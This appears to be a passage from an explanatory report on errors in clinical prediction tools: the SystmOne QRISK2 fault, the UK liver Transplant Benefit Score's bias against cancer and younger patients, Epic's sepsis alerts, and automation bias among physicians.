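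The estimate depends heavily on the invented 1%. At 0.1% the fault would cause about seven heart attacks or strokes, and at 5% about 330. The calculation also assumes that patients go untreated for the full ten years, although a review in 2016 could have led to earlier treatment, and it leaves out side effects in people who took statins unnecessarily. Nobody could tell the 66 victims apart from the other 199 people, who would have had a heart attack or stroke even with treatment.

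Some patients with a wrongly low score would have gone without a statin anyway, because GPs often don't prescribe one even when the score supports it. Finnikin and colleagues examined 686,560 cholesterol test results from 2012 to 2016, in practices that used a records system other than SystmOne. When a recorded QRISK2 score was high enough for a statin, the patient started one within 60 days only 19.2% of the time. Some patients may have declined, and others may have started later. If that rate also applied to SystmOne, it would take about 13,800 wrongly low scores to leave 2,650 people untreated.

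No published study appears to have measured the harm the fault caused. NHS England required practices in its 2017 review programme to declare how many patients needed a consultation to update their treatment plan. It doesn't seem to have published the totals, which would in any case have counted consultations rather than heart attacks. More generally, the PHG Foundation's *Risk prediction tools in primary care* found that few risk prediction tools reach clinical practice and that nobody systematically evaluates those that do.

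Net harm also depends on what GPs would have done without the calculator. In data from Finnikin and colleagues, 85% of new statin prescriptions followed NICE's guidance when the GP had recorded a QRISK2 score, compared with 44% when the GP had not. GPs who recorded no score seem to have relied mainly on total cholesterol. Those who recorded scores may have been more careful in other ways, so the calculator may not account for the whole difference. But the difference is large enough that a calculator with mostly small errors could well have done less harm than no calculator. This is a weak defence of the fault, since a correct version was available free online.

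### Repairing the software and finding the patients

TPP identified the errors in April 2016. The MHRA heard about them on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May, according to Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016). It also ordered TPP to disable the calculator, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. GP leaders told Pulse that pop-up messages about possible inaccuracy had already been appearing for some months. Pulse also reported that the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, had ordered a pause on new contracts with TPP. By 9 June the company had corrected the code matching, and the calculator had passed an external check.

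The correction prevented new errors but did not help patients who already had a wrong score. SystmOne had kept the old scores with the patients' records, so TPP could recalculate each person's risk and give every practice a list of patients to review. The health service's data agency traced patients who had since moved to practices that used other software and sent their old and new scores to their current GPs. Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), practices could claim a fee of £6.50, paid by TPP, for each patient they reviewed.

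The lists came too late for any patient who had already had a preventable heart attack. Weeks after the first ones went out, about half of the 2,500 affected practices had not opened theirs, according to Pulse's *Half of practices haven't begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*. A statin lowers the cholesterol reading that goes into the score, so if a patient on statins now scored 8%, GPs could not tell whether the patient had ever needed them. Geddes circulated advice to explain this uncertainty and let the patient choose whether to stay on the drug or try to do without it.

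Isolated human errors are usually harder to trace. Jukaku and Lamba (2025), in *Clerical error, clinical risk, and the automation of primary care*, describe the death of Alexander Reid, aged 28, from a rare reaction to the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. In 2004, when he was 11, a clinician had recorded his height as 145 cm and his weight as 145 kg, which gave a body mass index of 69. Nobody corrected the entry, and seventeen years later it marked him as clinically vulnerable, so he received an early invitation to be vaccinated. He had his first dose before officials began steering healthy people under 30 away from that vaccine, and when they did, they also advised people who had already had one dose to take the second.

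A simple search for impossible values could have found Reid's entry, and Jukaku and Lamba want software to flag such values as staff type them. Such a search would miss plausible errors, such as a height of 165 cm recorded for a man who is 175 cm tall.

Stored records can reveal some human errors in bulk, however. When GPs had not recorded a score, Finnikin and colleagues calculated one from the patient's notes. They found about 122,000 occasions when guidance supported a statin, but the patient started one on only 6.2% of them. A practice could run the same search on its own records and invite in the patients it finds. Tracing errors therefore depends more on having the right information in the records and a reliable rule to check it against than on whether a person or a program made the mistake.

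Ardens' *QRISK3 calculator* cites the incident among the company's reasons for not building an automatic calculator for QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, into GPs' records systems. Ardens instead directs GPs to the website, where they must type in 22 pieces of information, and warns them about human error. Jukaku and Lamba cite a study of laboratory tests in which staff mistyped 3.7% of results. If GPs made independent mistakes at that rate in four entries (height, weight, blood pressure and cholesterol), about one score in seven would contain an error, though many of the errors would be harmless.

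Built-in calculators avoid this retyping but still depend on correct codes. In 2023 EMIS, a rival of TPP, warned that its QRISK2 calculator used the old Read codes and could miss diagnoses recorded in a newer coding system, according to Pulse. Another supplier, Primary Care IT, announced in *December 2025* (2025) that its customers could calculate QRISK3 inside EMIS and save the result directly to the patient's record.

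## Britain's liver allocation score: cancer patients and younger patients

On 20 March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that matches donated organs to patients, began ranking most adults waiting for a liver in Britain with one formula, the Transplant Benefit Score. Since then, patients have had no other route to most national offers, whereas a GP who doubted a QRISK2 score could get another by typing the patient's details into a public website. For more than four years the formula rarely put cancer patients first, and it has favoured patients over 60 above younger people who are just as ill.

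A ranking error can be fatal, but few people are exposed to that risk. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation* (2025) recorded 662 people on the active list in March 2025. A wrong ranking also differs from a wrong dose or a missed tumour, because the liver still goes to somebody who needs it.

### How the score ranks patients

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the health service considered three goals for the scheme: giving each liver to the sickest patient (need), to the patient who would live longest afterwards (utility), or to the patient whose life a transplant would lengthen most (benefit). A different patient may get the liver under each goal. The service chose benefit.

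NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines the score as a subtraction:

**Transplant Benefit Score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant**

Both predictions cover only the next five years. The scheme offers each liver to the compatible patient with the highest score, then to the next highest if that patient's doctors decline it. According to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so a patient's score varies from one liver to another.

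Each prediction is the number of days a patient would live, on average, out of the roughly 1,826 days in five years. It is the sum of the patient's chances of being alive on each of those days. A patient certain to survive all five years would get about 1,826, whether they went on to live for six years or fifty.

The survival chances come from Cox regression, a standard statistical method that starts from the survival curve of a reference patient and adjusts it for everyone else. If the reference patient has a 90% chance of surviving a year, a patient whose risk of dying is twice as high at every moment has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If the reference patient's true chance is 80%, the second patient's chance falls to 64%. A mistake in the reference curve shifts every prediction based on it.

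People disagree about whether the liver score counts as artificial intelligence. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call it AI in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* because it comes from optimisation on data and is too complex for doctors or patients to work out in their heads. One reader replied that calling Cox regression "AI" was itself a kind of snake oil, and that the older system used a statistical rule too. The method is indeed decades old and much simpler than a chatbot. But any single rule applied to many cases can repeat the same error across them, and the liver score is such a rule whether or not it is called AI.

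### Why cancer patients rarely came first

The scheme's statisticians fitted separate models for patients with and without liver cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), published in The Lancet, criticised the result. According to Narayanan and colleagues' account of the critique, the model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival on the waiting list means a smaller predicted benefit from a transplant, so cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years.

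Raj and colleagues replied in The Lancet. According to a reader's comment under the essay, two of their points were that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the new score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The scheme's data support the point about stable livers. In the records used for the original models, median bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood as the liver fails, was 21 micromoles per litre in cancer patients and 57 in the others. When they joined the list, 4% of the cancer patients were in hospital, compared with 17% of the others.

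So the typical cancer patient may well have been able to wait longer than the typical patient without cancer. That doesn't answer the critique, which compared two patients with the same blood results and age. Having a tumour should not make one of them live longer. Narayanan and colleagues compare the fault with an older model that rated people with asthma as less likely to develop complications from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because hospitals sent asthmatic patients to intensive care.

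NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians traced much of the problem to the seemingly trivial choice of a reference year, which each model needed because survival on the list varied with the year in which patients joined it. The original version used the earliest year available, 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it, and treated everyone who joined after 2012 as if they had joined in that year. The models also had few deaths from which to estimate survival beyond two years, because by then most patients had received a transplant, died or left the list.

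In a companion paper, NHS Blood and Transplant applied 14 versions of the score to data from the scheme's first full financial year, which had 559 donors and 1,194 patient registrations. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list. Under the version then in force, a cancer patient ranked first for 5% of livers. When the statisticians used newer records but kept the earliest reference years, the share was 3%. When they used the same records with 2016 as the reference year, it was 21%.

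In practice, 12% of that year's livers went to cancer patients, more than twice the share the score would have given them. Transplant centres often decline a liver, which is then offered to other patients, and this probably explains much of the difference. Doctors' refusals thus unintentionally reduced the fault's effect.

The scheme's monitoring committee raised concerns about the small number of offers to cancer patients, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which oversees allocation policy, agreed to set up a working group. The working group recommended a version of the score with newer records, fewer predictors and reference curves drawn from published studies of similar patients. NHS Blood and Transplant introduced updated estimates on 4 October 2022, nearly three years after the advisory group's decision and about four and a half years after the launch.

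A more sudden fault lasted only eight days before staff removed it. On 11 September 2019, an untested change slipped into the liver scheme alongside new kidney and pancreas schemes and altered the number of patients who appeared as candidates for a liver, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

The simulations also show how scarcity changes the arithmetic of harm:

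| | Version in force in 2018–19 | Recommended version |
|---|---|---|
| Livers for which a cancer patient came first | 26 | 82 |
| Patients who died or became too ill and left the list | 49 | 48 |
| Estimated years of life, all patients | 4,086 | 3,886 |

The repair would have moved about 56 livers a year from other people to cancer patients, while the number of deaths and removals hardly changed. Total years of life would have fallen by 5%, by the scheme's own estimate. These figures come from a simulation that relied on the survival estimates that were in doubt. Still, they suggest that the fault affected who went without a liver much more than how many people did.

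### Why the score favours older patients

The second complaint concerns age. In 2024 researchers calculated scores from the records of 1,808 patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit, combined with representative synthetic data. Older and younger patients were equally ill on three standard measures of liver disease. Their predicted survival, in median days over five years, was very different:

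| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 | 26 |
| Without a transplant | 263 | 861 | −598 |
| First row minus second | 1,336 | 712 | 624 |
| Median score reported | 1,317 | 706 | 611 |

The subtraction comes within 20 days of the reported score in both groups. It doesn't match exactly because the median of many differences need not equal the difference between two medians.

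Of the older group's 624-day advantage, 598 days come from its shorter predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant differs little between the groups, mainly because of the five-year limit. About 85% of patients live for at least five years after a transplant, so most get a prediction of around four and a half years regardless of age. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although the health service adopted it to measure benefit.

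Suppose a transplant would let a 30-year-old live for 30 more years instead of two, and a 65-year-old live for 12 more years instead of one. The younger patient would gain 28 years and the older one 11. Under the five-year limit, however, those gains count as three years and four, so the older patient comes first.

In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group objected that the five-year limit understated what younger patients would gain. The developers chose five years because data from longer follow-up was not readily available. According to Narayanan and colleagues, even the developers' 2024 paper on the scheme discussed the limit without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

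The score has had a large effect on waiting times. BBC News reported that before it was introduced, patients aged 26 to 39 could expect to wait an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer than the over-60s. Sarah Meredith, then 31, had been on the list for two years with a rare complication of cystic fibrosis, and had moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital if she was called for a transplant.

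Younger adults were at a serious disadvantage, but they did receive livers. In the 2018–19 records that NHS Blood and Transplant used for its simulations, 41% of registered patients aged 17 to 49 received one of the livers studied, compared with 54% of those aged 60 or over. The Edinburgh modelling found that many younger patients needed very severe disease to reach a score likely to bring an offer, whereas older patients could reach one before they were ill enough to qualify for the list. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, overstated the effect when he told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

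### Which parts are errors

Whether the whole age effect is a mistake depends on what the scheme is for, which is disputed. NHS Blood and Transplant stated two aims when it introduced the score: to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. By the first aim, the five-year limit is an error in the choice of target, because the developers wanted to know how many years a transplant adds but built a model that predicts only how many it adds before an arbitrary cutoff.

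The same ranking looks much more reasonable when judged against the second aim. If the 65-year-old in the example gets today's liver and the 30-year-old gets another within two years, both survive. Olive McGowan, NHS Blood and Transplant's chief nurse, defended the scheme to the BBC by saying that it must prevent deaths on the list and help those most in need. Her defence is strong when younger patients can safely wait. The transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton doubts that they can. He sees them deteriorate on the list until a transplant is less likely to succeed, and some die before they get one.

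Data cannot settle how much weight each aim deserves, or whether other considerations should count. Trivedi reported that patients found the age effect especially unfair because younger patients were often born with liver disease, while older patients more often developed it through drinking. Some people would also object to a rule that penalised drinkers. Narayanan and colleagues accept that a life-saving scheme may add up years of life, but they want the public to choose that principle openly instead of inheriting it from a formula.

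Inaccurate predictions may also explain part of the age effect. The models estimated survival without a transplant using waiting-list records from years when doctors generally gave livers to the patients in greatest need. The sickest patients therefore tended to leave the records shortly before they would have died, which makes waiting look safer than it is. The developers gave extra weight to some of the remaining patients to compensate, but the Edinburgh researchers still warned that biases in the waiting-list data and the short follow-up might limit the accuracy of the predictions. They also noted that the American and Eurotransplant schemes, which rank patients by severity of disease, do not favour any age group.

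The cancer fault is the clearest error of the three, since nobody argued that a tumour protects the patient, but fixing it still required a judgement. The working group rejected versions of the formula that ranked cancer patients first for fewer than 10% of livers, and versions that ranked them first for a larger share of livers than their share of the waiting list. It chose between formulas using a rough idea of fair shares, which is not part of the score itself.

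Correcting the disadvantage to cancer patients also deepened the disadvantage to younger patients, because cancer patients tend to be older and giving them more livers leaves fewer for the young. Under the recommended version, patients aged 17 to 49 would have received 131 of the year's livers instead of the 156 they received, and patients aged 60 or over would have received 252 instead of 213. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any adjustment to favour one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group".

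### The same mistake in an American program

The best-known case of a wrong target is the American algorithm, described earlier, that predicted patients' spending instead of their illness and so passed over many Black patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a 2019 audit by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, simulated a correction. Black patients would have received 465 of every 1,000 places on the care programme instead of 177, so nearly three in ten places would have gone to different people.

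The American program handled a far larger population than the liver waiting list of several hundred, but a patient it passed over lost extra care, not necessarily a chance of survival. It was also simpler to fix, because hospitals already had records of illness that could replace the records of spending, and a care programme can take on more patients if its managers find the money. The liver scheme has no ready record of how long today's patients will live after a transplant, and it cannot make more livers. The American result is only a simulation of who would be selected, so it does not measure how much healthier anyone would have become.

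Both cases also show why checking a model's inputs is not enough. Narayanan and colleagues point out that public explanations of the liver score list its 28 inputs prominently, as though readers could judge its fairness from them. Removing age from the inputs would leave the five-year limit in place, so the score would still leave out most of the benefit of a transplant for someone with decades to live.

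### Whether the scheme saved lives

The strongest evidence for the scheme comes from *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues. It compared national records from before and after the launch and found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, while survival after a transplant did not worsen. Patients also lived longer after joining the list.

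Several of these researchers helped to design or run the scheme, which is a reason for care but not for dismissing a result drawn from a national registry. A bigger difficulty is that the scheme introduced the score and a single national list at the same time. Before 2018, livers went first to transplant centres by region, and doctors at each centre chose a patient according to need. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list, which made more livers available to very sick patients in poorly served regions, may explain part of the gain.

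Later figures are less encouraging. NHS Blood and Transplant's review of the scheme's first ninety months, completed in October 2025, reports the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant after joining the list. Within one year of joining, the share was 10% to 11% in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Within two years, it was 12% to 14% before and 9% to 14% since. In its worst years, the scheme has done no better on this measure than the system it replaced.

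The supply of livers may explain the decline better than the score does. The national scheme mainly distributes livers from donors who died after a brain injury, and transplants of these fell 31%, from 813 in 2017–18 to 561 in 2024–25. Over the same period, the active waiting list grew from 359 people to 662. With so few livers, even a perfect ranking would have left more people waiting. Estimating net harm would require knowing how the old regional system would have coped with the same shortage, which a comparison of the two periods cannot show.

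### One list and few ways around it

Under the regional system, doctors in one centre might undervalue a patient whom doctors elsewhere would have put first. A national formula scores the patient the same way everywhere. Meredith learned that her doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal against it. British liver transplantation does have a national appeals panel, but its approval does not automatically give a patient priority.

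This problem gets worse when the same formula ranks patients repeatedly. Suppose a patient should come first for ten livers in a row. If each ranking had an independent 30% chance of wrongly passing them over, their chance of missing all ten would be about six in a million. But a fault in how the formula treats their disease or age can make them miss all ten. Running several different models would help only if they did not all wrongly pass over the same patients.

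The score isn't used for every liver. Doctors at each centre still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which were used in 313 transplants in 2024–25. Children and people with sudden liver failure have separate priority. Within the national scheme, a random 10% of the livers that reach the ordinary adult list go to patients with less common conditions, ranked by waiting time. From March 2018 to September 2025, surgeons transplanted about 6,600 livers from deceased donors, about 2,400 of them into patients whom the score had put forward. The 2,400 figure leaves out several months of 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the scheme.

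PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 statement, calls the locally allocated livers a "lifeline" for some patients. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in a person's twenties or thirties. It wants centres to keep choosing who receives these livers until a revised national scheme has proved fair. Local choice is slower to standardise and harder to audit, but it let doctors help patients whom the formula had ranked too low.

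### What has changed since 2024

The score has changed little since the age effect became widely known. The ninety-month review records only one adjustment after the repair for cancer patients. In May 2023, the scheme stopped giving weight to whether a patient without cancer was in hospital.

The whole scheme was formally reviewed in 2025. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient organisations asked for the weight given to age to be reconsidered, the calculation to be independently reviewed and quality of life to be taken into account. The draft report that PSC Support answered in September moved considerably towards these requests. It recommended a simpler score centred on need, with no unadjusted use of age, and standard extra points for diagnoses that the score would otherwise undervalue. It also proposed an appeals process and a public tool that patients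 could use to calculate their own priority.

Centring the score on need would bring its stated aim into line with what the formula mostly did already. This change alone would not help younger patients, since a model of need that includes age could still rank them low. The recommendation on age therefore matters more to them than the change of aim.

PSC Support also complained that the scheme had gone more than five years without making adjustments already agreed. In November 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* described work on the likely impact of the recommendations as still under way. The following month Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe is one of the critics who reported the cancer fault in The Lancet, and he sat on the working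 group that fixed it.

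## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Unlike the British liver score, which doctors cannot overrule, a sepsis alert only warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, and a nurse or doctor decides whether to act. About half of American hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems, which released its first sepsis model in 2018. Three years later, researchers reported that the model had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at a large teaching hospital. Most of the patients it missed had received antibiotics in time anyway.

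### How a medical record becomes an alert

Sepsis is an extreme inflammatory response to infection that stops organs from working properly. It affects 1.7 million American adults a year, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's summary *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. The early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, also occur in many milder illnesses. Organs can fail while the infection goes untreated, and studies link prompt antibiotics and fluids to fewer deaths.

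Epic's first model used logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It gives each item in the record a weight, adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic set the weights using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

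Epic counted cases as sepsis if hospitals had billed them as sepsis, and it dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had therefore modelled the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. Hospitals, however, most need warning of the cases that clinicians have not yet noticed.

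### What the Michigan researchers counted

Singh and his colleagues examined 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, although it produced alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. The other counts below are calculated from these figures.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,080 | about 6,920 |
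| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,820 | about 31,530 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alerts' *sensitivity*, the share of real sepsis cases they found, was 843 out of 2,552, or 33%. Their *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that were right, was 843 out of about 6,920, or 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

The researchers also measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from those without it across all thresholds, using the usual measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan figure was 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely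 used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

Epic objected to the threshold of 6. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quoted the company's reply that 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net, and that a higher value would suit ward doctors and nurses. Epic also said that hospitals must tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would also have missed more cases than the 1,709 missed at 6. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold cannot explain why it was low.

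The disagreement over what counts as sepsis matters more. The Michigan researchers used criteria based on those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and they excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition, which was based on billing codes, but he thought such codes too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a test of another model, found that accuracy and warning time varied substantially with the definition. The differences in definition and timing therefore probably explain some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

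### Missed by the model, treated by the doctors

A missed alert harms a patient only if nobody else notices the illness in time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed still received timely antibiotics, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Among the patients it flagged, 183 did not. These figures allow a second table, for sepsis patients only:

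| | Timely antibiotics | Late or no antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| No alert | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

Clinicians treated about 66% of the sepsis patients in time, twice the share that the model flagged. They did so without its alerts, because the researchers excluded hospitalizations in which staff could have received them.

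The model's possible benefit lies in the 183 patients whom it flagged and clinicians treated late. They were 7% of all the sepsis patients and about 21% of the 867 whose treatment was late. The researchers' description of them as "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician" is easily misread as a share of the 867. Epic defended the model by citing the 183 patients as people who might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Staff would have had to respond to about 6,920 alerts to reach them, or 38 for each of the 183.

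Late antibiotics don't always change the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that earlier treatment would have saved 3% of the late-treated patients. Acting on every alert would then have saved five or six of the 183 patients with an alert. About 20 of the 684 patients with no alert would have died for lack of earlier treatment. Those deaths would add to the model's net harm only if staff had taken the absence of an alert as reassurance, because otherwise the patients would have died without the model too.

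Even the 183 may overstate what the model could add, because many of its correct predictions came after clinicians had begun to act. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then recalculated the model's accuracy using progressively earlier scores:

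| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians first acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor's order for them could raise the score. An alert that follows such an order may be correct, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. The model did no better than chance on the time-limited measure in the last row. That result comes from one hospital, and the earlier scores were also based on less information. A simple model that did not use clinicians' orders scored only 0.51 at the same stage, which suggests that predicting sepsis this early is hard for any software.

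### How false alerts cause harm

If the model had alerted staff once in each flagged hospitalization, the Michigan hospital would have had about 19 false alerts a day and fewer than three true ones. People who receive many false alarms tend to respond to fewer alarms, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Suppose a nurse checks every alert at first, but only half of them after weeks of false ones. The model still flags 33% of sepsis patients, but she now acts on alerts for only about 16% of sepsis patients. She may also respond more slowly to other warnings, such as those about dangerous drug combinations.

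Kamran and colleagues warn that staff who respond to false alarms may also cause harm, by giving unnecessary antibiotics and paying less attention to patients with sepsis whom the model has not flagged. They cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might reasonably balance alert fatigue against better decisions. The values in their own results were all far lower. Neither Michigan study measured how many alerts staff ignored, so both inferred the risk of fatigue from the number of alerts.

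Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for the same patient for several hours. This reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Raising the alert threshold usually makes alerts more accurate but also leads to more missed cases.

### One model, different errors

Hundreds of hospitals had the same model, but it performed better in some than in others. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

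If that is right, the model may fail on the same kinds of patient everywhere, and its accuracy may vary between hospitals because some admit more of those patients. A cancer centre, for example, could see more failures than a small community hospital. The average accuracy across all hospitals would then be a poor guide to the risk at either.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's pooled AUROC was a modest 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

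Epic had released a second version in 2022. It replaced logistic regression with a method that combines many small decision trees, and it lets each hospital adjust the model using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. To compare them, the researchers found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each system:

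| Health system | Threshold needed | Alerts that were right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory, Georgia | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, between 7% and 14% of the old model's alerts were correct. But a single national threshold of 29 would still catch fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% at Emory and MetroHealth, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected.

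Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the new model gives no reliable score that early without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, although staff may need less help to recognise someone so ill on arrival.

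In the cases it caught, the new model gave a median warning of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the study identified sepsis partly from antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so a patient whom clinicians never treated could not count as a case. The study therefore shows that the model can detect sepsis earlier than clinicians, but not how often it finds patients they would have missed.

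According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organizations still used the original.

### Whether patients do better with alerts

Measuring the accuracy of alerts is not enough to establish whether they help patients, and studies of their effect on treatment disagree. In a randomized study at one emergency department, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues showed staff the original model's alerts for 285 patients and silenced them for 313 others. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. But Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports a study in which many alerts came well after staff had ordered antibiotics and some patients with sepsis triggered none. The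 researcher Burgin told Healio that the model had not improved care.

How each hospital used the alerts may explain part of the difference. Tarabichi's team sent them to pharmacists as well as doctors, so a second person could help the patient get the drug sooner. The team's result is the stronger evidence because the study was randomized, though it comes from a single emergency department, which cannot represent hundreds of hospitals.

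*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used sepsis alerts. If 15 in every 100 patients would have died without alerts, that would mean about 12 deaths with them. Hospitals that introduce alerts may also improve their sepsis care in other ways, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference. The figure also covers sepsis alerts in general, so it cannot establish how much Epic's system helps. It does show that a system with many false alarms could still do more good than harm.

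### When clinicians follow a wrong suggestion

Alert fatigue leads people to ignore correct alerts. The opposite failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists became much less accurate when they saw a wrong rating that they believed came from an AI.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would correct an AI after seeing the results of their own decisions. They recruited 120 physicians online and analysed the results of the 105 who passed the attention checks. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and learned the patient's outcome immediately after each decision. A supposed AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to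 the drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. On average, each physician treated ten fewer patients in the second group, and about five fewer recovered as a result. The physicians later rated the drug from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both, so they were almost exactly right about the group in which they had used the drug less often.

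In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients with the favourable label and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both. Because they followed the label and treated most of the first group, they had few untreated patients in that group for comparison, which made the label's error harder to see.

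Unlike in ordinary clinical work, the physicians had no examination, history or test results to check the label against, so it was reasonable to defer to it at first. The study also had no comparison group that saw the same labels from a human expert. An earlier version of the study, with members of the public, gave similar results without attributing the labels to an AI, so the physicians may have been trusting a medical classification more than a machine.

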